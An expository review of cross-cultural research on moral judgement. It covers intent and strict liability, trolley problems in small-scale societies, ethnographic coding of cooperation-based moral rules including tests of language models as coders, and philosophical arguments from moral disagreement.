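The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that people in different societies may have understood the task differently. He doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" have similar enough meanings across cultures to compare the ratings numerically. The Yasawans had given all the acts similarly mild ratings, so perhaps they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the right way to answer. The theft story also involved strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Earlier fieldwork there had found that villagers consider it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from one another.

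Yasawans gave different answers about accidents and deliberate acts when asked what the man had intended, and they judged a blow in self-defence more mildly than an unprovoked one. These differences don't fit the suggestion about the middle of the scale. A habit of answering harshly or mildly could not explain the result either, because it would affect the high-intent and low-intent stories alike. A habit of avoiding strong answers is harder to rule out, since it would shrink the gap between the two kinds of story.

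Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. The team had chosen to collect comparable data on many stories in many places, which left less time to understand any one result in depth. They had also avoided making up explanations. Thom Scott-Phillips, another participant in the discussion, then asked how the team could claim that moral judgements themselves vary.

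Barrett answered that experienced ethnographers had helped to design and translate the stories, and that ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together. That is a good reason to think participants were making moral judgements of some kind, since people may call a piece of tuna bad but do not want to punish it. It is less clear that they were all judging the same thing, because some may have been judging the man's conduct and others the harm to the village.

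Sperber proposed studying each society separately first. Anthropologists in perhaps ten places would answer the same short list of questions: which harms people judge differently if they were accidental, which they judge the same either way, and whether people condemn an intention that nobody carries out. The anthropologists would combine fieldwork with experiments designed for that society, and compare the results mainly in words. This would give a better understanding of each society but a less exact comparison between them. Doing some of this work before a standardized study would also help, because researchers who learned early that a story about a stranger's bag makes little sense in a village could still change the story.

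### Incest in Madagascar

Astuti's research in Madagascar is one of Sperber's models for this approach. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long fieldwork in three regions of the island, where people believe that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. These disasters happen even if the couple did not know they were related, and they also strike innocent people, who have to help pay for the rituals that put things right. A researcher who asked only about incest could easily conclude that intentions do not matter to the Malagasy.

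But intentions matter a great deal in everyday cases. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident only has to apologise and replace it, but someone who does it on purpose must replace it and may also have to face the village assembly and pay more. The effect of breaking most food taboos also seems to depend on whether the person knows about them. Astuti told 15 adults about a foundling whose adoptive parents knew nothing of the birth family's taboos, and 12 of them said that breaking those taboos would not harm the child.

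People consider intentions even when they discuss incest. They said that a brother and sister who were separated at birth and later slept together were not at fault, but that their families would still suffer terribly. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people judge who is to blame separately from what the act does to the community.

A single rating can mix judgement of a person's conduct with judgement of the outcome. Someone who hears that a man accidentally poisoned the well and answers "very bad" may be rating the damage to the water rather than what the man did. Asking about punishment and reputation, as Barrett and colleagues did, reduces this problem but may not remove it, because people might see punishment as compensation for the victims. Astuti and Bloch asked only a few people about the bucket and did not report counts, so their evidence shows that some people in these communities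 draw the distinction, but not how many.

### Kinship and intent

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, used the ten-society data to test the theory that intentions count for less where people depend heavily on their kin. They give three possible reasons:

- In a dense network of relatives, knowing someone's obligations may predict their behaviour well enough, so their private motives are less worth working out.
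- When a man from one clan kills a man from another, the clans can agree that he did it but will probably disagree about whether he meant to. Ignoring motives removes one cause of feuds.
- Strong kinship may sharpen the line between insiders and outsiders, and people may think less about the motives of outsiders.

An ethnographer from each site, who did not know the hypothesis, described nine local practices, such as cousin marriage, clans and extended households, and the researchers averaged these into a kinship intensity score. The gap between moral judgements of high-intent and low-intent acts was 1.35 standard deviations in Los Angeles and 1.80 in Storozhnitsa, where kinship was weakest. It was 0.85 among the Sursurunga and 0.08 in Yasawa, where kinship was strongest. On average, the gap shrank by 0.30 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity.

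The reported range for this last figure, 0.22 to 0.39, is probably too narrow. The statistical model included differences between societies in how harshly they judged overall, but kinship was the only factor in it that could change the effect of intent from one society to another. This treats more than a thousand answers as separate evidence about kinship, although there are only ten kinship scores. Galton's problem reduces the evidence further, since Yasawans and the Sursurunga speak related languages. Curtin and colleagues also registered their hypothesis only after some preliminary analysis, though they later repeated the work with newly coded kinship data. The Himba don't fit the theory well, because they had a lower kinship score than the Yasawans but still showed no significant overall effect of intent.

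The norm against guessing at other people's thoughts is a rival explanation for the Yasawan result. Curtin and colleagues describe an experiment by McNamara and others that compared indigenous Fijians, who have this norm, with Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans, who do not. The indigenous Fijians judged accidents more harshly than the other groups, but gave intentions more weight after the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts. Curtin and colleagues take this as a sign that the indigenous Fijians were not just withholding their views about intentions. That is plausible, but participants could also have taken the prompt to mean that mentioning intentions was acceptable.

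Written records show that strict liability, or holding people responsible for harm whether or not they meant it, extends beyond a few islands. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographies of 146 societies and found enough information on 38. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 of these, partly present in 10 and absent in 12. Three quarters of the cases involved a death, so the records provide much less evidence about smaller wrongs. Societies with stronger kinship were somewhat more likely to have strict liability, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

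### Differences between situations

Barrett, who worked on both studies, later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that people in every society they reviewed consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. American law, for example, holds the owner of a wild animal responsible for any injury it causes. Ordinary Americans also ignore intentions when they judge speeding drivers, and think accident victims should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm.

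Societies that seem to ignore intentions often do so only for certain purposes. Village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea disregard intentions when settling a first offence, because the aim is to restore peace, but they send serious and repeat offenders to formal courts that require evidence of intent. The Ku Waru, also of Papua New Guinea, say that nobody can know another person's mind, yet Ku Waru parents talk with small children about lying more than North American parents do. Their norm may reflect distrust of what people say about their motives rather than a lack of interest in those motives.

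Some apparent differences in how much weight societies give to intentions could also be disagreements about what counts as careless. People who depend on scarce water may think that nobody should put anything into a shared well without being certain it is safe. They would then blame the man in the story for taking the risk, even though he did not mean to poison anyone.

These examples are a good argument against calling any society indifferent to intentions, but the statistical evidence that situations matter more than cultures is weaker. In the ten-society data, the effect of intent varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between the four kinds of wrong (0.25). Barrett and Saxe stress a larger figure of 0.64, but this measures how differently the societies rated the four wrongs regardless of intent, for example whether they consider theft much worse than eating forbidden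 food.

### Trolley problems in Nicaragua and Papua

Trolley problems are even harder to use across societies, because they involve unfamiliar machines and strange coincidences. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) presented them to Mayangna and Miskito farmers in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 people. They also wrote versions in which a cattle stampede replaces the trolley and a gate replaces the switch.

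In the first of two studies, 95 adults said whether they would act. About 94% said they would divert the trolley or the stampede towards one man to save five. To stop the trolley, 78% would push a man in front of it, and 62% would do the same to stop the cattle. All these figures are higher than the averages Awad and colleagues found across 42 countries. As in those countries, the villagers were less willing to push than to divert, but the difference was clear only for the stampede.

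In the second study, 120 adults rated a man who had already made the sacrifice. In every story, at least 60% called his decision good or very good. The ratings for pushing and diverting hardly differed, and people did not judge calling a man into danger to be worse than staying silent as he walked into it.

Many participants explained their ratings without being asked, usually by comparing one death with five. Some mentioned consequences that a Western student would be unlikely to think of, such as the work of burying five people or the loss to a small population. These comments suggest that most participants understood the stories and answered sincerely. But individual answers were not very stable. Among people who took part in two rounds of the first study, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%.

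The Yali, who farm in the highlands of Papua in Indonesia, gave almost the opposite response. Winking and Koster report that the Yali were less willing to sacrifice one man for five than any population studied before. According to PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021), Michał Białek, one of the researchers, said that participants feared revenge by the dead man's relatives, possibly against the whole village. Their refusal could therefore reflect a calculation that acting would risk more deaths than the story mentions, rather than the strong rule against killing that a Western psychologist might infer.

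Both peoples farm and live in small communities, but their answers lie at opposite ends of the known range. A researcher who had visited only one of them might have attributed the result to small-scale life in general. The Yali study also shows why researchers should ask people for their reasons, since the Yali's choice alone would have been easy to misread.

### Wrongs that are long ago or far away

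The same methods can also reveal a common pattern. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) tested for moral parochialism, the tendency to judge a wrong less severely when it happens outside one's own time and place. An influential theory in psychology predicts instead that adults consider harm and injustice equally wrong everywhere, whatever anyone in authority says.

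The researchers interviewed 237 adults in California, Storozhnitsa and five small-scale societies, with between 30 and 49 participants at each site. Participants judged seven acts, including theft, rape, wife-beating and bribing a witness. They then judged each act again, first supposing that a local authority had said it was "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and then that it had happened far away in another society.

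In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had a clear effect in four societies and a weaker, uncertain one in the other three. The changes were largest in Storozhnitsa and smallest in Yasawa, with California in the middle. Even so, participants did not usually judge the acts acceptable.

The repeated questions may account for some of this. Someone who hears the same question again with one detail changed may assume the answer should change too. Anyone who began at "extremely bad" could move in only one direction, so careless or inconsistent answers would look like milder judgement. Asking some people to rate the same act twice with nothing changed would have shown how large this effect was. Participants may also have been reporting what people in the distant society would think. Fessler and colleagues consider this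 unlikely to explain the whole pattern, partly because people often think of the past as more moral than the present, but they cannot exclude it.

### What thirty people per society can show

A sample of about thirty people is enough to detect a large difference between societies. If half of a random sample of 32 people would punish an accident, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, and about 25 points for the difference between two such samples. That is precise enough to show that intent affects judgements differently in Los Angeles and Yasawa, but not to rank the societies in between.

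Showing that something has no effect is harder. A Yasawan sample of average size would provide about 64 judgements of high-intent acts and 64 of low-intent ones. The gap of 0.08 standard deviations would then have a margin of error of roughly 0.35, so the true gap could be as large as 0.43, about a third of the gap in Los Angeles. For theft alone, there would be only about 16 judgements of each kind, and the margin would double to 0.7. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of intent on how Yasawans judge theft.

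Interviewing more people in the same villages would reduce these margins, but explaining why societies differ requires more societies. With ten independent societies, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant by the usual standard, whether researchers interview 30 people in each or 3,000. A team that can conduct 600 interviews would learn more about kinship from 30 people in each of 20 societies than from 60 in each of ten, provided that the added societies are not closely related to the first ten.

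The number of societies also limits claims about universals. If 35% of the world's societies lacked moral parochialism, Fessler and colleagues would have had about a one in twenty chance of finding it in all seven of their societies, even if they had drawn them at random and measured each one perfectly.

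## Comparing moral codes from ethnographic records

Interviews in even ten societies take years, but anthropologists have already described the morals of hundreds. Researchers can turn these descriptions into data by *coding* them. They collect passages on a subject, choose which features to look for, and record whether each passage contains them. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used this method to look for seven moral rules in the records of 60 societies.

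### Morality as cooperation

The seven rules come from morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of evolved instincts and cultural inventions that solve recurring problems of cooperation. Curry and colleagues take the problems from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. They focus on non-zero-sum games, in which one person's gain need not be another's loss.

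| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so helping them can spread those genes | Help your family |
| Some goals require several people to act together | Help your group |
| People who exchange favours can cheat | Return favours and avenge injuries |
| Rivals could injure each other, but a display of strength may settle the matter | Be brave |
| The weaker rival can avoid a fight by giving way | Defer to superiors |
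| Rivals want something they could divide | Divide disputed resources fairly |
| Rivals want something that one of them already holds | Respect property |

According to the theory, people in every society will judge these kinds of behaviour morally good. It allows exceptions only when one form of cooperation interferes with a larger one, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank.

### Coding the records of 60 societies

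Curry and colleagues used the Probability Sample of the Human Relations Area Files, which covers societies spread across the world to limit Galton's problem. They took the paragraphs that professional indexers had already labelled "Ethics" or "Norms", then searched for more using terms for each rule, such as "brave", "coward" and "hero". After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs, or about 607,000 words, from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

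Coders used a codebook to decide what to count. A passage counted as fairness only if it described people dividing something to settle or prevent a dispute, which excluded ordinary sharing. Coders marked a behaviour as good if the passage presented it as right, virtuous or a duty, or presented its opposite as wrong. They marked it as bad in the reverse case and otherwise left the entry blank.

Two of the instructions favoured the theory. The phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval on its own, although an ethnographer can use either phrase without reporting that anyone approves. The codebook also described the rule against theft as covering a person's own group "at least", so praise for robbing outsiders would not clearly count against it.

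Having people code the same texts independently shows whether a codebook is clear. Curry and Mullins coded every paragraph, discussed their differences and kept 1,426 paragraphs as relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded these and agreed with them on 87% of 9,982 decisions. But most answers were blank, and two coders who usually leave blanks will often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

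kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With chance agreement of about 69.5%, kappa was

(0.872 − 0.695) / (1 − 0.695) = 0.58,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. For fairness it was only 0.14, even though the coders again agreed on 87% of the decisions. At least one side saw fairness in 207 paragraphs, but both sides saw it in only 22. The third coder had been counting general sharing.

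The three coders discussed every difference until they agreed. This made the final codes less independent than the first ones, because two of the coders knew the hypothesis and had discussed the differences with the third. The problem affects how often each rule appears more than whether people approve of it, because the coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement but never about whether the judgement was favourable.

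The hardest decision is how to interpret a rule's absence from a society's record. If the record never mentions bravery, the society's members may not value it, or the ethnographer may have focused on other topics, such as marriage. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven rules, with a correlation of 0.43, so many absences probably come from thin records. Curry and colleagues reasonably treat an absence as missing information rather than evidence against a rule, but it cannot be evidence that the rule is universal either.

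Other databases have similar gaps. Klemp's *What Oral Traditions Are About and What They Say* reports that the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample has 1,717 variables, but the average variable covers only about 105 of the 186 societies. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods across 15 cultures, warns that the gaps in coded records are often systematic. Systematic gaps can bias results even when the database is large.

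### How often the rules appeared

The final data contain 962 moral judgements from 761 paragraphs. All but one were favourable.

| Rule | Kappa at first coding | Favourable judgements | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 0.52 | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Help your group | 0.47 | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Return favours and avenge injuries | 0.66 | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Be brave | 0.65 | 101 | 32 (53%) |
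| Defer to superiors | 0.56 | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 0.14 | 17 | 9 (15%) |
| Respect property | 0.75 | 218 | 54 (90%) |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer wrote that they admire open theft because it shows that the thief does not fear other people. Seven other passages about the Chuuk support respect for property. Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as admiration for dominance outweighing the rule against theft.

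The average society had 4.4 of the seven rules, so it is unlikely that many societies think it wrong to help kin or return favours. The results count strongly against the view that moral codes have nothing in common. The evidence on fairness is much weaker because it covers only nine societies. If 28% of societies rejected the fairness rule, a random sample of nine would miss all of them about one time in twenty. A random sample of 54, the number of societies with evidence on property, would have the same chance of missing them all if about 5% of societies rejected the property rule.

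Curry and colleagues also found no significant differences between six world regions in how often the rules appeared, but each region had only nine to eleven societies. If a rule appears in five of ten societies, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed large regional differences.

In a World Economic Forum (2019) article, Curry claimed that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". The paper itself calls the seven rules "plausible candidates" for universal moral rules, which is closer to what the data support.

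### A machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) replaced the human coders with word lists to cover more societies. They and five colleagues collected words and phrases for following or breaking each rule. They expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and removed false matches, such as the many synonyms for the male genitals that it returned for "member". The finished lists include "clan" and "nanna" for family, and "bandit" and "carjack" for violations of property.

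A program then calculated what percentage of the words in a paragraph came from each list. Alfano and colleagues ran it on all 9,653 paragraphs labelled "Ethics" in the archive, which covered 256 societies, including the original 60. Another 75 societies had no such paragraphs.

They validated the program against the earlier hand coding of 2,436 paragraphs. Each list was the best predictor of its own rule, so the lists do pick up the intended subjects. The program was right about 80% of the time, but its results for family values show why this is less impressive than it sounds:

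| | Human coders found the rule | Human coders did not |
|---|---|---|
| Program found the rule | 110 | 469 |
| Program did not | 28 | 1,829 |

Only 19% of the program's detections were correct, and always coding "absent" would have been right 94% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

These errors add up when researchers use results from paragraphs to classify whole societies. The program wrongly found family values in about 20% of the paragraphs that lacked them. If one detection is enough to credit a society with family values, and the errors are independent, a society with ten such paragraphs has about a 90% chance of being credited wrongly. Among the original 60 societies, the program found fairness in 58%, while hand coding found it in 15%.

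Among the 196 new societies, the program's figures ranged from 43% for fairness to 88% for group loyalty. All seven figures were 7 to 19 percentage points lower than those for the original 60 societies. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar errors in both sets, so the true frequencies should be similar too. Hand-coding a random sample of the new paragraphs would have tested this.

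The program also does not distinguish praise from blame, so a passage that calls helping one's family good gets the same score as one that calls it bad. The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers writing about ethics use words related to these seven subjects in every region of the world, but it cannot confirm that people in the new societies judge cooperation favourably.

The program did find regional differences in how often these words appear:

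| Subject | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Asia, 1.13% of words | South America, 0.67% |
| Group | Europe, 0.57% | Oceania, 0.19% |
| Reciprocity | Europe, 0.21% | North America, 0.09% |
| Heroism (bravery or generosity) | Europe, 0.91% | North America, 0.27% |
| Deference | Oceania, 0.38% | South America, 0.13% |
| Fairness | Asia, 0.06% | North and South America, 0.02% |
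| Property | North America, 0.19% | Middle East, 0.08% |

The European average for heroism is more than three times the North American one, a substantial difference. Alfano and colleagues consider these regional differences small because region explained less than 6% of the variation between paragraphs. But most paragraphs contain no words from a given list, so scores vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to region.

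It is less clear that these are differences in morals. Property words were rarest in societies with commercial economies, at 0.04% of words, compared with at least 0.15% in every other kind of economy. People in commercial economies presumably care about property as much as anyone, but ethnographers may discuss it there under trade or law instead of ethics.

### Rules the search could not find

Curry and colleagues coded ethnographic records for seven moral rules, so their study could not discover an eighth. Their published search terms cover those seven rules and include none for chastity or the treatment of the dead. The team still came across moral views about honesty, hard work, chastity, hospitality, gossip and some forms of purity, but the codebook had no category for them. Some of these could be as common as bravery, which appeared in 53% of the societies.

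The psychologist Paul Bloom raised a related objection in a commentary published with the paper. He argued that to show that morality is about cooperation, researchers also have to show that people do not moralize other things. Yet people care about what happens to corpses, and they condemn sexual acts with no obvious connection to cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, pointed to the Indian prohibition on killing cows and to bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides.

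Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may concern cooperation. Infidelity breaks an agreement between partners, and a badly handled corpse can spread disease. Hindus who call the cow their mother may be treating it as family. Some of these explanations are plausible, but the team offered them only after hearing the objections. A theorist with seven kinds of cooperation to choose from could probably find one to fit almost any rule.

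Bloom also asked what evidence would refute the theory, and gave the examples of anarchists who reject deference and utilitarians who see no special duty to kin. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for societies with such views and found none, so these people are probably outliers. That is a fair answer about whole societies, but it does not address the rules that seem unrelated to cooperation.

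A stricter test would use two groups of coders. The first would list everything that a society is recorded as praising or condemning, and the second, without knowing the theory, would decide which items involve cooperation. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* comes closer to this by deriving its categories from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment, rather than from an existing theory.

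The philosopher David Wong argued that morality also gives people ideals of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire a gracefully performed ritual partly for its beauty. Curry and colleagues replied that people have many goals, but only the cooperative ones are moral. This reply comes close to making the theory true by definition.

### Which rule comes first, and whom it protects

Finding a rule in a society's record does not show what happens when it conflicts with another, so two societies could have all seven rules and still disagree whenever those rules conflict. The coders found 18 passages that described such conflicts, half of them between family and group. They had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, but they could not measure this.

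The coding also does not record whom a rule protects. Societies that respected property differed over whether women and children could own things and whether people could own other people. A rule that protected a slave owner's claim could therefore count as support for property.

People in the same society may also disagree about what a rule requires. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn money. The player who worked more thought the fairer split was in proportion to the work, while the other thought it was equal shares. Both answers would count as support for the fairness rule. Curry and colleagues accept that moral rules can be self-serving and say that the theory predicts this.

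### What ethnographers add and leave out

Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages their program had selected and found two contradictory accounts of the Navajo. The ethnographer Downs wrote that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid, while another ethnographer, Ladd, wrote that they regard help as free and recognize no moral obligation to return it. The two may have spoken to different people or asked different questions, or one may have been wrong. A database with a single entry for each society cannot show this disagreement, so researchers should code each source separately before combining them.

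Other passages seem to contradict the seven rules. According to one account, the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Ethnographers also reported that the Pashtun, Greek herders, the Bedouin and the Wogeo of Oceania admired some kinds of theft. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal even from one another.

Alfano and colleagues think most of these cases show one rule competing with another. This explains the thefts well, since several ethnographers say that people admired the thief's courage. It fits the !Kung less well, because the passage describes people who place no value on warlike bravery. The coders of the original 60 societies had no separate code for indifference, though Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed explicit cases and saw none.

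The archive's indexers also influenced the results. Their definition of "Ethics" lists loyalty, courage and respect for parents as examples of ideals, and cowardice and neglect of kin as examples of wrongdoing. They were therefore especially likely to apply the label to passages about several of the seven rules, and values not on their list were easier to miss.

Most of the archive is in English and consists of outsiders' descriptions of other people's morals. It seldom lets researchers compare men with women or rich with poor. An ethnographer who mainly interviewed elders might well report that everyone respects elders. Folklore avoids some of these problems because it consists of stories that people tell one another. Klemp used a language model to code the positions taken in 2,564 recurring story elements. However, a story's moral may differ from the rules its tellers live by.

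### Language models as coders

A language model can use context, unlike a word list. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 567 passages about rituals in 73 cultures. The team included Mullins and Whitehouse, who also worked on the 60-society study. The models coded 115 features of the rituals, and the researchers compared nearly all of the models' answers with a single expert's.

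The researchers measured performance with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best model averaged 0.41, where 1 is a perfect score. For comparison, the word list for family values would score about 0.31 on its own task. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which ethnographers usually describe explicitly. Scores fell below 0.30 for features that required interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. Longer passages produced more false detections.

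Human coders also made many mistakes. For six kinds of coordinated behaviour, such as singing in unison, agreement between two people averaged a kappa of 0.57. The coders seldom reported a behaviour that was absent, but they missed about half of the real cases. Most of the models instead reported too many cases. Agreement between models averaged a kappa of only 0.23, so a majority vote among several models would be a weak safeguard against errors.

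The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 Nano, all from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. Goodall and colleagues also gave the models definitions without worked examples. The models' scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model could do with a detailed codebook.

Two other studies had better results. In *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) used GPT-4, an older model, to code ritual fasting in 56 societies. The model matched or exceeded human coders on well-defined features and found things they had systematically overlooked. The researchers used its disagreements with the human coders to improve their definitions, so the results depended partly on human supervision.

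*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested models on interviews about humanitarian needs. With a detailed codebook, the best models agreed with experts 87% to 93% of the time, though simple percentages like these can include a lot of chance agreement. Solís Arce (2025), in *Ethnographic Perspectives*, describes a larger project already under way, a dataset built by using language models to code ethnographies, digitized books and journal articles.

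None of these tests measured how well a model codes moral rules. A team that uses one for this should have people code a random sample of passages from every region and report the model's precision and recall for each region, because errors that vary by region could look like moral differences. In the ritual study, the models did slightly worse on texts from Oceania, and the only model with web access did better on European texts than on any others.

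## What moral disagreement between societies shows

Experiments and ethnographies suggest that societies share some moral rules but disagree about others. Some philosophers take the disagreement as evidence against *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or does. A realist can say that slavery was wrong even in societies where almost everyone accepted it.

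### Mackie's argument from relativity

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of this argument in 1977 and called it the argument from relativity. It has four steps:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. One possible explanation is that people perceive objective moral facts, but mostly perceive them badly. Another is that moral codes reflect ways of life.
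3. Ways of life explain the differences better.
4. The differences are therefore some reason to doubt that objective moral facts exist.

Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and not the other way round. He accepted that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, and he did not think this explained why societies disagree about marriage.

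The fourth step does not follow from the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that ways of life could explain people's moral codes even if there are moral facts. Most people who wash their hands before eating do so because they grew up with the habit, but handwashing still prevents disease. Mackie's third step therefore shows at most that the variety of moral codes gives realism no support.

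A more direct version of the argument adds a premise about what people can know:

1. If people can discover moral facts, then those who are well informed, impartial and careful will mostly come to agree about them.
2. On many moral questions, such people would still disagree.
3. On those questions, either there are no moral facts or people cannot discover them.

Few realists want to defend moral facts that nobody can discover. Some reject the first premise, and Enoch argues in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement does not undermine even a strong form of realism. But most of the debate is about the second premise, which is partly an empirical claim.

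### How realists explain disagreement

Realists reply that most moral disagreement has causes that better information or clearer thinking would remove. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes several such causes, and a study can check for each.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Different circumstances | Two societies allow killing only in extreme need, but only one has famines in which parents cannot feed every child | Ask people in both about the same fully described case |
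| Different factual beliefs | People disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder | Ask about the facts as well, and compare people who agree on them |
| Self-interest | Slave owners defend slavery | Ask people who have nothing to gain or lose |
| Too little reflection | People repeat a rule without having considered objections to it | Ask again after they have discussed the objections |

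Mackie had anticipated the reply that societies apply the same basic principles in different circumstances. He thought it only partly successful, because people also judge acts by their immediate reactions, and these vary too.

Realists can also accept that some moral questions have no correct answer, for instance because a term such as "person" is vague. This is of limited help to them, because the most competent people should notice when a question has no answer and stop holding firm opinions about it. Many of the fiercest disputes are between competent people with firm opinions.

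Because of these replies, a long list of unfamiliar customs gives little support to the argument from disagreement. The argument needs disagreements that would survive if everyone had the facts, set aside their own interests and thought carefully. Researchers cannot observe people in that ideal state, so they can only rule out the other explanations as far as possible and judge whether the remaining disagreement would last. Their conclusion also depends on the standard for "ideal". If it requires knowing everything, no study of human beings is relevant, but if it requires only ordinary good sense, a great deal of disagreement obviously survives.

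### Brandt among the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt lived among the Hopi of Arizona to study their ethics and published the results in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006), he learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected to this, though many white Americans would have.

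Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference and found none. His informants did not think that animals were insensitive to pain, or that an afterlife would make up for their suffering. They even seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude.

Brandt's study of the Hopi is much better evidence than a traveller's report of the custom, because he tested the most obvious factual explanations for the moral difference. But he could only test the explanations he thought of. The difference may also be less basic than it looks, since people who object to rough play with a bird may accept hunting for sport. They would then agree with the Hopi that amusement can justify an animal's death, but disagree about which amusements do.

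#### Moody-Adams's objections

In 1997 the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticized Brandt's study and the general practice of drawing philosophical conclusions from fieldwork. One of her objections is that people argue about the rules of their own society, so a person who tells a visitor what "we" believe may be giving one side of the argument.

A statement about a whole society can hide much of the disagreement within it. Suppose 60% of people in one society approve of a practice and 40% in another do. A random person from the first society will disagree with a random person from the second 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Two random people from the same society will disagree 48% of the time, which is almost as often.

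The first step of Mackie's argument against moral realism already includes disagreement within societies, so pointing to such disagreement does not help defend realism. It does make a society's moral code harder to identify, and a few informants are not enough to establish one. Researchers can address this problem by interviewing a random sample and reporting how opinions are distributed.

Moody-Adams's other objection is harder to answer. The same event can mean different things in different societies, so two peoples who seem to disagree about an act may not have the same act in mind. For example, Hopi adults might have seen the children's game as practice in handling animals, while a visitor saw only cruelty. Moody-Adams thought fieldwork could never fully rule out such differences in understanding.

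The Yali of Papua show that this worry is realistic. They refused to sacrifice one man to save five, which looked like a strict rule against killing until participants mentioned that they feared revenge by his relatives. But the case also counts against her pessimism, because the researchers found the misunderstanding by listening to the people they studied. Like most empirical research, fieldwork cannot exclude every alternative reading, but it can make some of them unlikely.

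Defenders of fieldwork add that the objection affects both sides. If outsiders can never know how people understand a situation, realists cannot know that moral disagreements are mostly superficial. That is correct, but the uncertainty still favors realists, because anyone who argues from disagreement against realism has to show that the disagreement is real, while realists may have other grounds for their view.

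### Honour and violence in the United States

Differences in understanding are less of a problem when the people who disagree share a language and a country. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) therefore have a promising case in research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who compared white Americans in the South and the North. In surveys, Southerners were more likely than Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified" and to disapprove of a man who did not respond with violence.

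Nisbett and Cohen also tested employers' reactions to a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, the applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In another, he had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

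Nisbett and Cohen attribute this to a *culture of honour* in much of the South, in which men must answer insults with force to protect their reputations. Many early settlers there came from herding societies, such as parts of Scotland. A thief can take a herd in one night, and where the law was weak, a reputation for violent revenge protected a man's animals. The attitude outlasted the herding economy.

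Doris and Plakias argue that none of the realists' usual explanations fits this case. The two groups agree about what counts as an insult, and no difference in their religious beliefs seems relevant. Southerners do not appear to profit from being quick to fight, and there is no reason to consider either group irrational. Doris and Plakias conclude that the disagreement would probably survive under ideal conditions, though they don't claim to have ruled out every other explanation.

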